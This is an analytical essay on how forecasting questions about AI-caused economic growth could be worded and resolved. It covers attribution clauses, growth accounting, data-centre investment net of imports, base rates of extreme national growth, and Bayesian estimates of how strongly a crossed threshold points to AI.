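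This design separates disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy, which a single growth threshold mixes together. But only one scenario will be the best match, so nobody will be able to score the growth forecasts for the other two.

The gap between two conditional forecasts can also reflect causes other than AI. Suppose AI has no effect on growth, and there is a 10% chance of a war that disrupts chip supplies. With war, the economy shrinks by 2% and rapid AI progress is impossible. Without war, the economy grows by 3% and there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. Expected growth is then 3% given rapid progress and 2.4% otherwise. The difference of 0.6 percentage points arises entirely because rapid progress happens only when there is no war.

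In the rapid scenario, the experts Karger and colleagues surveyed expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, but attributed only about half of the fall to AI. A growth question could likewise ask how much growth forecasters expect and how much of it they attribute to AI.

### A named judge

Some question authors reserve the final decision for themselves. The Manifold market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* is about forecasting skill, not growth, but its fallback rule would also suit a question about causes. If there is no clear result in time, the market resolves to the author's "subjective credence" that an existing AI system could have out-forecast the community. The author promised not to trade in the market.

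Resolving a question to a percentage makes sense when the evidence is mixed. If a country grew by 22% and the judge thought it 70% likely that AI was responsible, the question could resolve to 70% instead of a definite yes or no. Caplan has promised to judge his own bet with Karnofsky, but he has money on the outcome, and there is no safeguard against self-interest. Even with an impartial judge, traders have to forecast the judge's opinion as well as the economy, and over a long period the judge may die or lose interest.

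### What proof of cause would take

Economists already have a standard way to break growth into parts, called growth accounting. As *AI and the Economy* (2026) explains, a country can produce more by using more labour, capital or natural resources, or by getting more value from the same inputs. With only capital and labour as inputs, the usual formula is approximately

growth in output = *a* × growth in capital + (1 − *a*) × growth in hours worked + growth in total factor productivity

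Here *a* is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital. Economists measure everything except total factor productivity, which is the growth left over.

Suppose output grows by 20%, capital grows by 30%, hours worked fall by 2%, and *a* is 40%. Capital then contributes 12 percentage points of growth and hours contribute −1.2, which leaves 9.2 for productivity. The formula doesn't isolate AI's contribution. If data centres make up two-thirds of the growth in capital, they account for 8 of its 12 points. The productivity gain might come from AI, better management or errors in the data. AI's share of growth, including data centres, is 40% if none of that gain came from AI and 86% if all of it did.

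Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) describe the same difficulty in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They warn that economists may wrongly divide AI's gains between capital and productivity, and add that the gains may be spread across all the industries that buy AI as an input.

Another approach is to estimate which tasks AI can do, how many of them firms will find it worthwhile to automate, and how much this will save. According to Karger and colleagues, Daron Acemoglu used this approach to forecast that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also working from estimates of the tasks AI can do, forecast 0.5 to 1.3 points, at least seven times as much. A resolver who used this approach to measure AI's past contribution would need the same kinds of estimates and would face similar disagreements.

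Neither method directly estimates how much the economy would have grown without AI, which is normally needed to show that AI caused the growth. An economist has to construct that counterfactual. One shortcut is to extend the trend from before 2023 and attribute anything above it to AI. Soto and colleagues describe this method for investment in computers, and warn that it may become less reliable as other trends affect the data. A resolver who used it in 2032 would be relying on a trend that ended a decade earlier. S&P Global's *How AI Is Reshaping the Global Economic Outlook* (2026) notes that AI's effect is already visible in American data on data centres, software and household wealth, but that it is harder to estimate how the economy would look without AI.

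Even with a perfect estimate of growth without AI, the question has to specify how much of the growth AI must have caused. AI caused *some* of the growth if the economy would have grown more slowly without it. AI caused *most* of it if growth without AI would have been less than half as fast. AI was *necessary* if growth would have missed the threshold without it. The table applies these tests to a threshold of 20%. All the cases except Ireland are invented.

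| Case | Actual growth | Growth without AI | Some | Most | Necessary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI boom in an otherwise ordinary year | 24% | 3% | yes | yes | yes |
| Oil boom with a little help from AI | 21% | 19% | yes | no | yes |
| Oil boom together with a larger AI boom | 45% | 21% | yes | yes | no |
| Oil boom with trivial use of AI | 43.6% | 43.5% | yes | no | no |
| Ireland in 2015 | 24.6% | 24.6% | no | no | no |

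"Some" is too weak to be useful, because almost every economy will use AI for something. "Necessary" would count an oil boom in which AI added just enough growth to reach the threshold, but exclude a year in which AI added 24 percentage points. A better test is whether AI itself added at least 20 points. This test gives "yes" in the first and third cases and "no" in the others, which is probably what most people who write "due to AI" mean.

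### Data centres as a test case

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Investment in information processing equipment grew at a 37.4% rate, according to Wiseman's Associated Press report, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Economists have been trying for more than a year to work out how much of America's growth comes from this kind of spending.

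The national accounts have no line for AI, so Soto and colleagues add up categories that contain a lot of AI spending: software, data centres, power facilities, and computers and related equipment. All but the data centres also include spending unrelated to AI, such as ordinary office computers. Each category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate, as with a country's contribution to world growth.

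American companies import much of this equipment. Like Guyana's oil vessels, a server made in Taiwan is counted as investment and then subtracted as an import, so it adds nothing to American GDP. The table shows how much this matters. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the figures from Soto and colleagues. The 92% figure comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, as reported by Gizmodo, and the TD Securities estimate comes from TMGM's *US GDP*. The last row comes from Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING.

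| Period | Estimate | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | Furman | 92% of growth | |
| October–December 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| October–December 2025 | TD Securities | | about −0.6 points |
| January–March 2026 | Soto and colleagues | 1.18 points (56% of growth) | 0.73 points (35% of growth) |
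| Year to April–June 2026 | Knightley | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |

Furman's estimate led to headlines such as *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025). An economist at Pantheon Macroeconomics, quoted by Fortune (2026), attributed only 0.3 of the 2.5 percentage points of average growth in the first three quarters of 2025, or 12%, to AI-related sectors. Goldman Sachs' chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said that AI investment added "basically zero" to growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo. A question about whether AI caused most of America's growth that year could have resolved either way, depending on which estimate the resolver found first.

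Economists can disagree even about whether AI's contribution to growth was positive. For the last quarter of 2025, Soto and colleagues found a small positive contribution, while TD Securities found a negative one. TD Securities also subtracted imported semiconductors, which may explain part of the difference. For the third quarter of 2026, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows AI-related investment and AI-related imports roughly cancelling out, after the BEA revised both upwards.

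Subtracting imports is right for a question about one country's output, but it doesn't show that America would have grown just as fast without AI. TD Securities found that AI lowered growth in late 2025 in accounting terms, yet argued that growth would have been weaker without the investment boom.

Without AI, some of the money and workers it uses would have gone elsewhere. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, cites widespread reports that data centres have left other builders short of construction workers. Knightley finds that business investment outside technology shrank year on year for six straight quarters. Figures that simply add up AI spending therefore overstate what AI added to growth.

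Rising share prices have the opposite effect, because people spend more when they feel richer. Knightley estimates that households have gained $33 trillion in financial wealth since ChatGPT's release and spend about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar. That comes to roughly $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP. He attributes the whole gain to AI, although share prices would probably have risen somewhat without it. An attribution clause should specify whether growth from a stock-market boom counts as caused by AI.

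The import problem disappears for world output, because one country's imports are another's exports. A Taiwanese server that adds nothing to American GDP when it is imported still counts toward Taiwan's GDP. S&P Global describes strong AI-related exports across Asia, but says recent gains may come more from higher prices than from larger volumes. A boom in a chip-making country would be "due to AI" in the sense that AI companies bought the chips, even if nobody in that country used AI.

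### Does spending on AI count?

Without AI, nobody would have built these data centres, so AI counts as a cause of the growth under an ordinary test of causation. But the growth comes from people pouring concrete and installing servers because they expect AI to be profitable. A data centre adds to GDP while builders are working on it, even if nobody ever switches it on. Cotra defines transformative AI by the effect of using the software, and a construction boom wouldn't show that effect. Soto and colleagues similarly distinguish investment-led growth from transformative effects on productivity and jobs. In July 2026 they judged that the evidence fitted a buildout.

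Excluding AI investment from the growth that counts could also exclude the event that forecasters care about most. In many scenarios of explosive growth, AI systems design chips, run factories and build more data centres, and much of the extra output is investment. A better counterfactual keeps people's spending plans the same and removes only the work that AI systems do. A new data centre would then count as growth from AI if AI-controlled robots built it, and as ordinary growth if people did. Existing data would not make this calculation easy.

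Data-centre investment alone could decide a question with a 4% or 5% growth threshold, but almost certainly not one with a 20% threshold in an economy as large as America's. Fortune cites an estimate by Apollo Global Management that the largest data-centre companies will invest $646 billion in 2026, about 2% of American GDP. To add one point of growth in a year, this spending would have to double, with half of the increase going on imports. To add 20 points, it would have to grow elevenfold, with none of the increase going on imports.

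Official figures can also miss growth that AI did cause. In *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, an article in the IMF's magazine, Estevão (2026) argues that GDP overstates AI's immediate contribution by counting huge capital spending, and understates its wider effect by missing productivity gains. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2025 that AI had added $160 billion to American output since 2022, of which measured GDP included only $45 billion (Fortune, 2025). An attribution study could credit AI with output that the official growth rate leaves out, so a clause should require the study and the growth rate to use the same definition of GDP.

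### When AI and a war raise output together

Baker reports that in the third quarter of 2026, AI investment was soaring, share prices were raising household spending, and the war with Iran was driving double-digit growth in military spending. Growth was 3.4%, below the thresholds in these questions, so nobody has to decide which of these was responsible. A larger war and more capable AI could together push growth past a threshold, and the resolver would then have to decide whether AI was the cause.

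Suppose a country would grow by 2% with neither a war nor advanced AI, by 6% with AI alone, and by 12% with a war alone. With both, it grows by 22%, because the government orders huge numbers of drones and AI runs the factories that make them. Removing only AI would lower growth by 10 points, and removing only the war would lower it by 16. These reductions add up to 26 points, but AI and the war together added only 20. The sum is too large because both reductions include the 6 points of growth that occur only when AI and the war are combined.

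Economists sometimes divide such a joint gain with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could arrive. AI adds 4 points if it arrives before the war and 10 if it arrives after, for an average of 7. The war adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, for an average of 13. The two averages add up to the full 20-point gain. But the rule requires growth estimates for three scenarios that didn't happen (AI without the war, the war without AI, and neither), and a bettor could dispute any of them.

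In this example, AI was necessary to reach a 20% threshold, since growth without it would have been 12%. The war was also necessary, and AI did not cause most of the growth by any of these measures. If a question says only "due to AI", the resolver could answer either yes or no.

AI may also cause growth indirectly. Two countries might go to war over chip factories and mobilise as the United States did in 1941. AI would then have led to the growth by causing the war, though no AI system had produced anything. A clause that refers to work done by AI systems excludes this case, whereas "due to AI" arguably includes it.

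### Three sample clauses

A question writer who trusts official economists could use a clause like this:

> This question resolves "yes" if a country's real GDP in a calendar year is at least 20% above its highest level in any earlier year, and the OECD or the IMF estimates, within three years, that work done by AI systems added at least 20 percentage points. Spending on AI does not count as work done by AI. If neither body publishes an estimate, the question resolves "no".

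The last sentence is the weakness, because neither body is obliged to estimate how much an economy would have grown without AI. The question could therefore resolve "no" during a real AI boom because nobody had made that estimate. Korinek and McKelvey, in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, propose developing the AI GDP measure further. This would help if statistical offices adopted the measure, but it wouldn't show how much slower growth would have been without AI.

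A clause for world output can avoid the need for a study by combining time order with an exclusion for war:

> This question resolves "yes" if real gross world product in a calendar year is at least 30% above its highest earlier annual level, that year begins after a named Metaculus question on human-level AI has resolved "yes", and military spending that year is below 10% of gross world product.

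Anyone could resolve the question with three pieces of published information. However, it excludes only the non-AI cause its author thought of, so a boom from cheap fusion power would still count if it came after the milestone. The question would also resolve "no" if AI-driven growth led governments to spend a tenth of the proceeds on an arms race.

For a private bet between people who can agree on judges, a panel is more flexible:

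> If real GDP in any calendar year is at least 20% above its highest earlier annual level, three economists named in advance, with no stake in the outcome, each estimate how much GDP would have grown from that earlier level without work done by AI systems. The question resolves to the share of them whose estimate is below 5%. If GDP never reaches the threshold, the question resolves "no".

If two of the three judges put the figure below 5%, the question resolves to 67%, and the bettors split the pot in that proportion. The 5% limit allows for ordinary growth but excludes most oil and war booms. The panel can also consider causes that nobody foresaw. But the bettors are then partly forecasting three people's opinions, and those people must stay available and impartial until the bet ends. If two of them had joined AI companies by 2035, the bettors would need to find new judges, possibly when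 one side already expected to lose.

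## How much a crossed threshold would tell us about AI

If a question has no attribution clause, a "yes" is evidence of AI only if growth would probably have stayed below the threshold without it. That depends mainly on whose output the question measures and from what starting point.

### Six events and four wordings

The table applies four wordings to the six kinds of non-AI event. "Large rich country" means one like the United States.

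| Event | Any country, 15% in a year | Large rich country, 15% above its earlier peak | World, 15% above its earlier peak | World, 30% above its earlier peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemic rebound | Yes: the Maldives in 2021 | No: US output in 2021 was 3.8% above its 2019 level | No: world output was 3.3% above its peak | No, for the same reason |
| War mobilisation | Yes: the US in 1941–1943 | Yes: each of those years started from a record | No: three-quarters of the world economy would have to match the US in 1942 | No: even the US in 1942 fell short |
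| Post-war recovery | Yes: Kuwait, Bosnia, Libya | No: rebuilding doesn't count until output passes its old peak | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
| Oil boom | Yes: Guyana | No: a new field is too small a share of output | No: Guyana adds about 0.01 points | No, for the same reason |
| Asset relocation | Yes: Ireland in 2015 | No: Ireland's extra output would be about 0.25% of US output | No: most of the gain is another country's loss | No, for the same reason |
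| Rebasing | Only if the resolver mixes old and new accounts | Only if the resolver mixes them and the revision is very large | Only with mixed accounts and an upward revision of about 12% | Only with mixed accounts and an upward revision of about 26% |

Raising the first column's threshold to 30% would exclude the American mobilisation and Ireland, but Guyana, Libya and the Maldives would still meet it. War mobilisation is the only real boom on the list that meets the existing threshold in a large rich country.

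The two world columns are almost the same. None of these six events comes close to a 15% or a 30% threshold, so the higher one does little more to guard against them. It is mostly useful for guarding against causes that nobody has thought to list.

### Extreme growth since 1961

Growth above 15% is rare for a single country, but there are about 200 countries. The GitHub user bumbeishvili has posted a copy of the World Bank's growth table that runs to 2017. The first 24 economies by country code, from Aruba to Belize, have about 1,010 yearly growth rates in the table. According to the World Bank's *Metadata Glossary*, these are real rates in local currency, so exchange rates don't affect them.

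The table below counts the years that reached each threshold. The fourth column counts those that would still have reached it if growth were measured from the country's earlier peak. That count is an upper limit, since some series start too late to include the true peak. The last column covers the world economy from 1961 to 2025.

| Threshold | Country-years | Share of all country-years | Also reached from the earlier peak | World years |
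| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 19 | 1.9% | 12 | 0 |
| 20% | 12 | 1.2% | 5 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.3% | 1 | 0 |

Oil explains about nine of the 19 cases: five in the United Arab Emirates, three in Azerbaijan and one in Angola. Another five were recoveries from war, four of them in Bosnia. Two of the three years above 30% were also in Bosnia. The third was in Azerbaijan, during its 2006 pipeline boom, and is the only one of the three that would still count under a peak clause.

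The Bahamas shows how a recovery can satisfy such a clause. Its output fell by 29% over 1974 and 1975. In 1979 it grew by 26%, from 7% below its earlier peak to 17% above it.

Many of the countries with the most extreme growth come later in the alphabet, so the sample probably understates how often such growth happens. In 2004 Iraq grew by 52.3%, Chad by 38.0% and Liberia by 21.8%, according to The World Factbook's *Rank Order*. Iraq and Liberia were recovering from wars, and Chad had just begun to export oil. In 2023 Macao grew by 80.5% as casino visitors returned, according to the CIA's *Real GDP growth rate*.

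Growth this fast seldom lasts. In *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations*, Gootjes, de Haan and colleagues identify 134 periods of unusually fast growth across 181 countries between 1951 and 2023. These periods lasted 13.4 years on average, and output per person grew by an average of 5.9% a year. But in *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences*, Werker (2012) counts 33 cases since 1960 in which a country averaged at least 10% growth a year for eight years or more, so a question requiring 10% growth sustained over eight years could still resolve "yes" without AI.

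### Why the world total is steadier

World growth is a weighted average, so if one country booms while another slumps, the two partly offset each other. Suppose that each country's growth typically strays from its average by *σ* percentage points, and that any two countries' growth rates have a correlation of *ρ*. World growth then typically strays by

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) × *H*)

where *H* is the sum of the squared shares of world output. If the United States produces 25% of the total, China 18%, and 190 equally small economies the rest, *H* is about 0.097. The world then averages out shocks about as well as ten equal countries would, not two hundred, because so much output comes from two of them.

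With *σ* at 4 points and no correlation between countries, world growth varies by about 1.2 points. If the correlation is 0.5, the figure rises to 3.0, and adding more countries would hardly reduce it, because averaging dampens local events such as an oil discovery but does little to dampen a shock that hits every country.

A regional shock can have little effect on forecasts of world growth. Between January and June, the World Bank cut its 2026 growth forecast for the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan by 2.7 percentage points, to 1.6%, but cut its world forecast by only 0.1 points.

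The pandemic was the opposite case, since it hit nearly every country at once. Deeper recessions also tend to be followed by stronger first-year recoveries, according to the World Bank's *Global recovery* (2026). Averaging doesn't remove a rebound shared by many countries, but the peak clause does. A world question needs both, because averaging covers other cases that the peak clause misses.

Transfers between countries, like the patents that moved to Ireland, need neither protection, because they largely cancel in the world total.

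### From a "yes" to the chance that AI caused it

Bayes' rule turns these risks into a probability. Let *a* be the chance that AI pushes growth past the threshold before the deadline, and *n* the chance that something else does so if AI doesn't. Then

P(AI | "yes") = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *n*)

The sample gives a rough value of *n* for the question of whether any country will grow by 30% in a year. If 0.3% of country-years reach 30% and there are 200 countries, the expected number of such booms is 0.6 a year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 45% in a single year and 99.8% in ten. They aren't quite independent, since Bosnia and Guyana each had several in a row, but this hardly changes the ten-year figure.

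No such record exists for the world question, so its *n* is a guess. The values of *a* are guesses too, and readers can substitute their own.

| Ten-year question | Any country, 30% in a year | World, 30% above its earlier peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that AI pushes growth past the threshold (*a*) | 10% | 6% |
| Chance that something else does, if AI doesn't (*n*) | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a "yes" | 99.8% | 6.1% |
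| Chance of AI, given a "yes" | 10% | 98% |

After a "yes" on the first question, the probability that AI causes such growth at some point in the ten years stays at 10%. The probability that AI caused the "yes" is lower, because an oilfield or a ceasefire would probably have settled the question first.

Stating the same rule in odds shows how much a "yes" should move someone who starts from a different view. A "yes" multiplies the odds that AI caused such growth by 1/*n*, which is 1,000 for the world question and 1.002 for the any-country question. A sceptic who gave AI a one-in-a-thousand chance on the world question would have to raise it to about one in two, which would still leave other explanations about as likely as AI.

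The 0.1% figure is the weak point, because the historical record can't establish a risk that low. If the world had a 4.5% chance each year of growing by 30% without AI, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no such year between 1961 and 2025. Over ten years, a risk that high would make *n* about 37%, and the probability that AI caused a "yes" would be only 15%. The reason to believe *n* is much lower is that the known causes of extreme growth are all too small or too local to make the whole world grow by 30%. If *n* were 2%, the probability that AI caused a "yes" would be 76%.

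### Another transformative technology

A new technology other than AI is the hardest cause to rule out at world scale, because it would produce a real and lasting boom that starts from a record level of output. No clause about peaks, prices or accounts would exclude such a boom.

Davidson puts the chance that AI will be able to do any remote worker's job by 2080 at about 45%, and the chance that such AI leads to explosive growth at about 60%. If nobody develops such AI, he still gives explosive growth by 2100 a 2% chance, though he calls this figure less stable than his others and thinks 5–10% could be reasonable.

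His estimates imply a 27% chance of explosive growth after such AI arrives and about a 1% chance without it. This table shows how AI's share of the total depends on the figure he was least sure of.

| Chance of explosive growth if nobody develops such AI | Share of the total probability that involves AI |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 96% |
| 5% | 91% |
| 10% | 83% |

These shares apply to a stricter standard than a single year of high growth. In this part of his report, Davidson counts growth as explosive only if output per person grows by more than 30% a year for over ten years, which excludes rebounds and statistical jumps.

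Davidson bases the low figure on a theory of why growth sped up before about 1880. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. This feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy could spend its extra output on more AI workers. Another technology could do the same only if it also let people turn extra output into more or better minds. Davidson names whole-brain emulation (the mind uploading that Cotra also mentioned), artificial wombs, genetic engineering and radical biotechnology. He adds that people could decide to have as many children as possible.

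Most of these non-AI routes are slow. A child takes about twenty years to become a worker, so for the workforce to grow by 30% a year, each generation would have to be about 190 times as large as the one before. Genetic engineering faces the same delay unless it works on adults. Brain emulation avoids this delay because anyone with enough computers could copy an emulated worker as easily as an AI. Many forecasters would also care least about a false positive from brain emulation, because cheap digital workers would transform the economy whether they started as software or as people.

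Fusion power and other sources of cheap energy don't fit the theory, since they don't add minds, but they could still cause a large one-off rise in output. Davidson's low figure depends on trusting the theory, and he gives a good reason not to trust it completely, which is that an economist in 1600 would probably not have foreseen the Industrial Revolution. By his account, world growth first passed 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, each time leaving the range people had seen before.

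Later work has mostly changed the estimate for AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews a dozen arguments for and against, and puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". It defines explosive growth as roughly ten times the rate typical of today's richest economies, and warns against much confidence in the estimate, partly because it applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Combining even odds for AI with Davidson's 2% for everything else would raise AI's share to about 98%.

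That warning also applies to the 2%. If the models fail under new conditions, we can't rely on them to rule out technologies as causes of explosive growth.

### Longer horizons and higher thresholds

The next table repeats the calculation for the world question, with growth measured from the earlier peak. The first figure in brackets is the assumed chance that AI pushes growth past the threshold by the deadline (*a*). The second is the chance that something else does if AI doesn't (*n*), based on an assumed constant yearly risk of 0.3%, 0.05% and 0.01% for the three thresholds respectively.

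| Threshold | 3 years | 10 years | 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 53% (1%, 0.9%) | 86% (15%, 3%) | 88% (60%, 20%) |
| 15% | 77% (0.5%, 0.15%) | 96% (10%, 0.5%) | 96% (50%, 3.7%) |
| 30% | 87% (0.2%, 0.03%) | 98% (6%, 0.1%) | 99% (40%, 0.7%) |

Crossing a higher threshold is stronger evidence of AI-driven growth, because raising the threshold reduces the chance of crossing it without AI more than the chance of crossing it with AI. For example, if trend growth is 3%, an economy that suddenly returned to trend would grow by more than 8% after only two years below its old peak, but it would need eight years below that peak to grow by more than 30%.

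A longer horizon makes a crossed threshold stronger evidence of AI, but only up to a point. Between three and ten years, AI's assumed chance of causing a crossing rises at least twentyfold at the two higher thresholds, while the other risks only triple. After ten years, both keep accumulating, and the strength of that evidence barely changes. If both yearly risks were constant from the start, the length of the horizon would not affect which cause was likelier to come first.

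So the year in which growth passes the threshold is more informative than the deadline. Davidson thinks growth could take decades to reach 30% even after AI can replace human workers, though he considers that a cautious assumption and expects it to take years. A world boom in 2028 would therefore be weaker evidence about AI than one in 2040. His 45% estimate also dates from 2021. If it were 80% and his other figures were unchanged, AI's share of the chance of explosive growth would be 99%.

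Some models that forecast explosive growth don't include AI. One, by Davidson's colleague David Roodman, fits a curve to world output since 10,000 BCE, and its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043. Davidson's own variant gives more weight to recent data. Each time output grows by 60%, the variant multiplies the growth rate by a ratio drawn at random from history. It gives explosive growth a 10% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2093. If explosive growth arrived, somebody who relied on either model alone would have no grounds for attributing it to AI. Davidson trusts such curves only if AI can replace workers, because otherwise higher output would still not lead to more minds.

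A second year of data can be as informative as a higher threshold. Suppose nine in ten AI booms would pass 8% again the next year, measured from the new peak, but only one in ten other booms would, because rebounds and revisions end quickly. Two years in a row above 8% would then raise the ten-year figure for that threshold from 86% to 98%, the same as for a single year above 30%.
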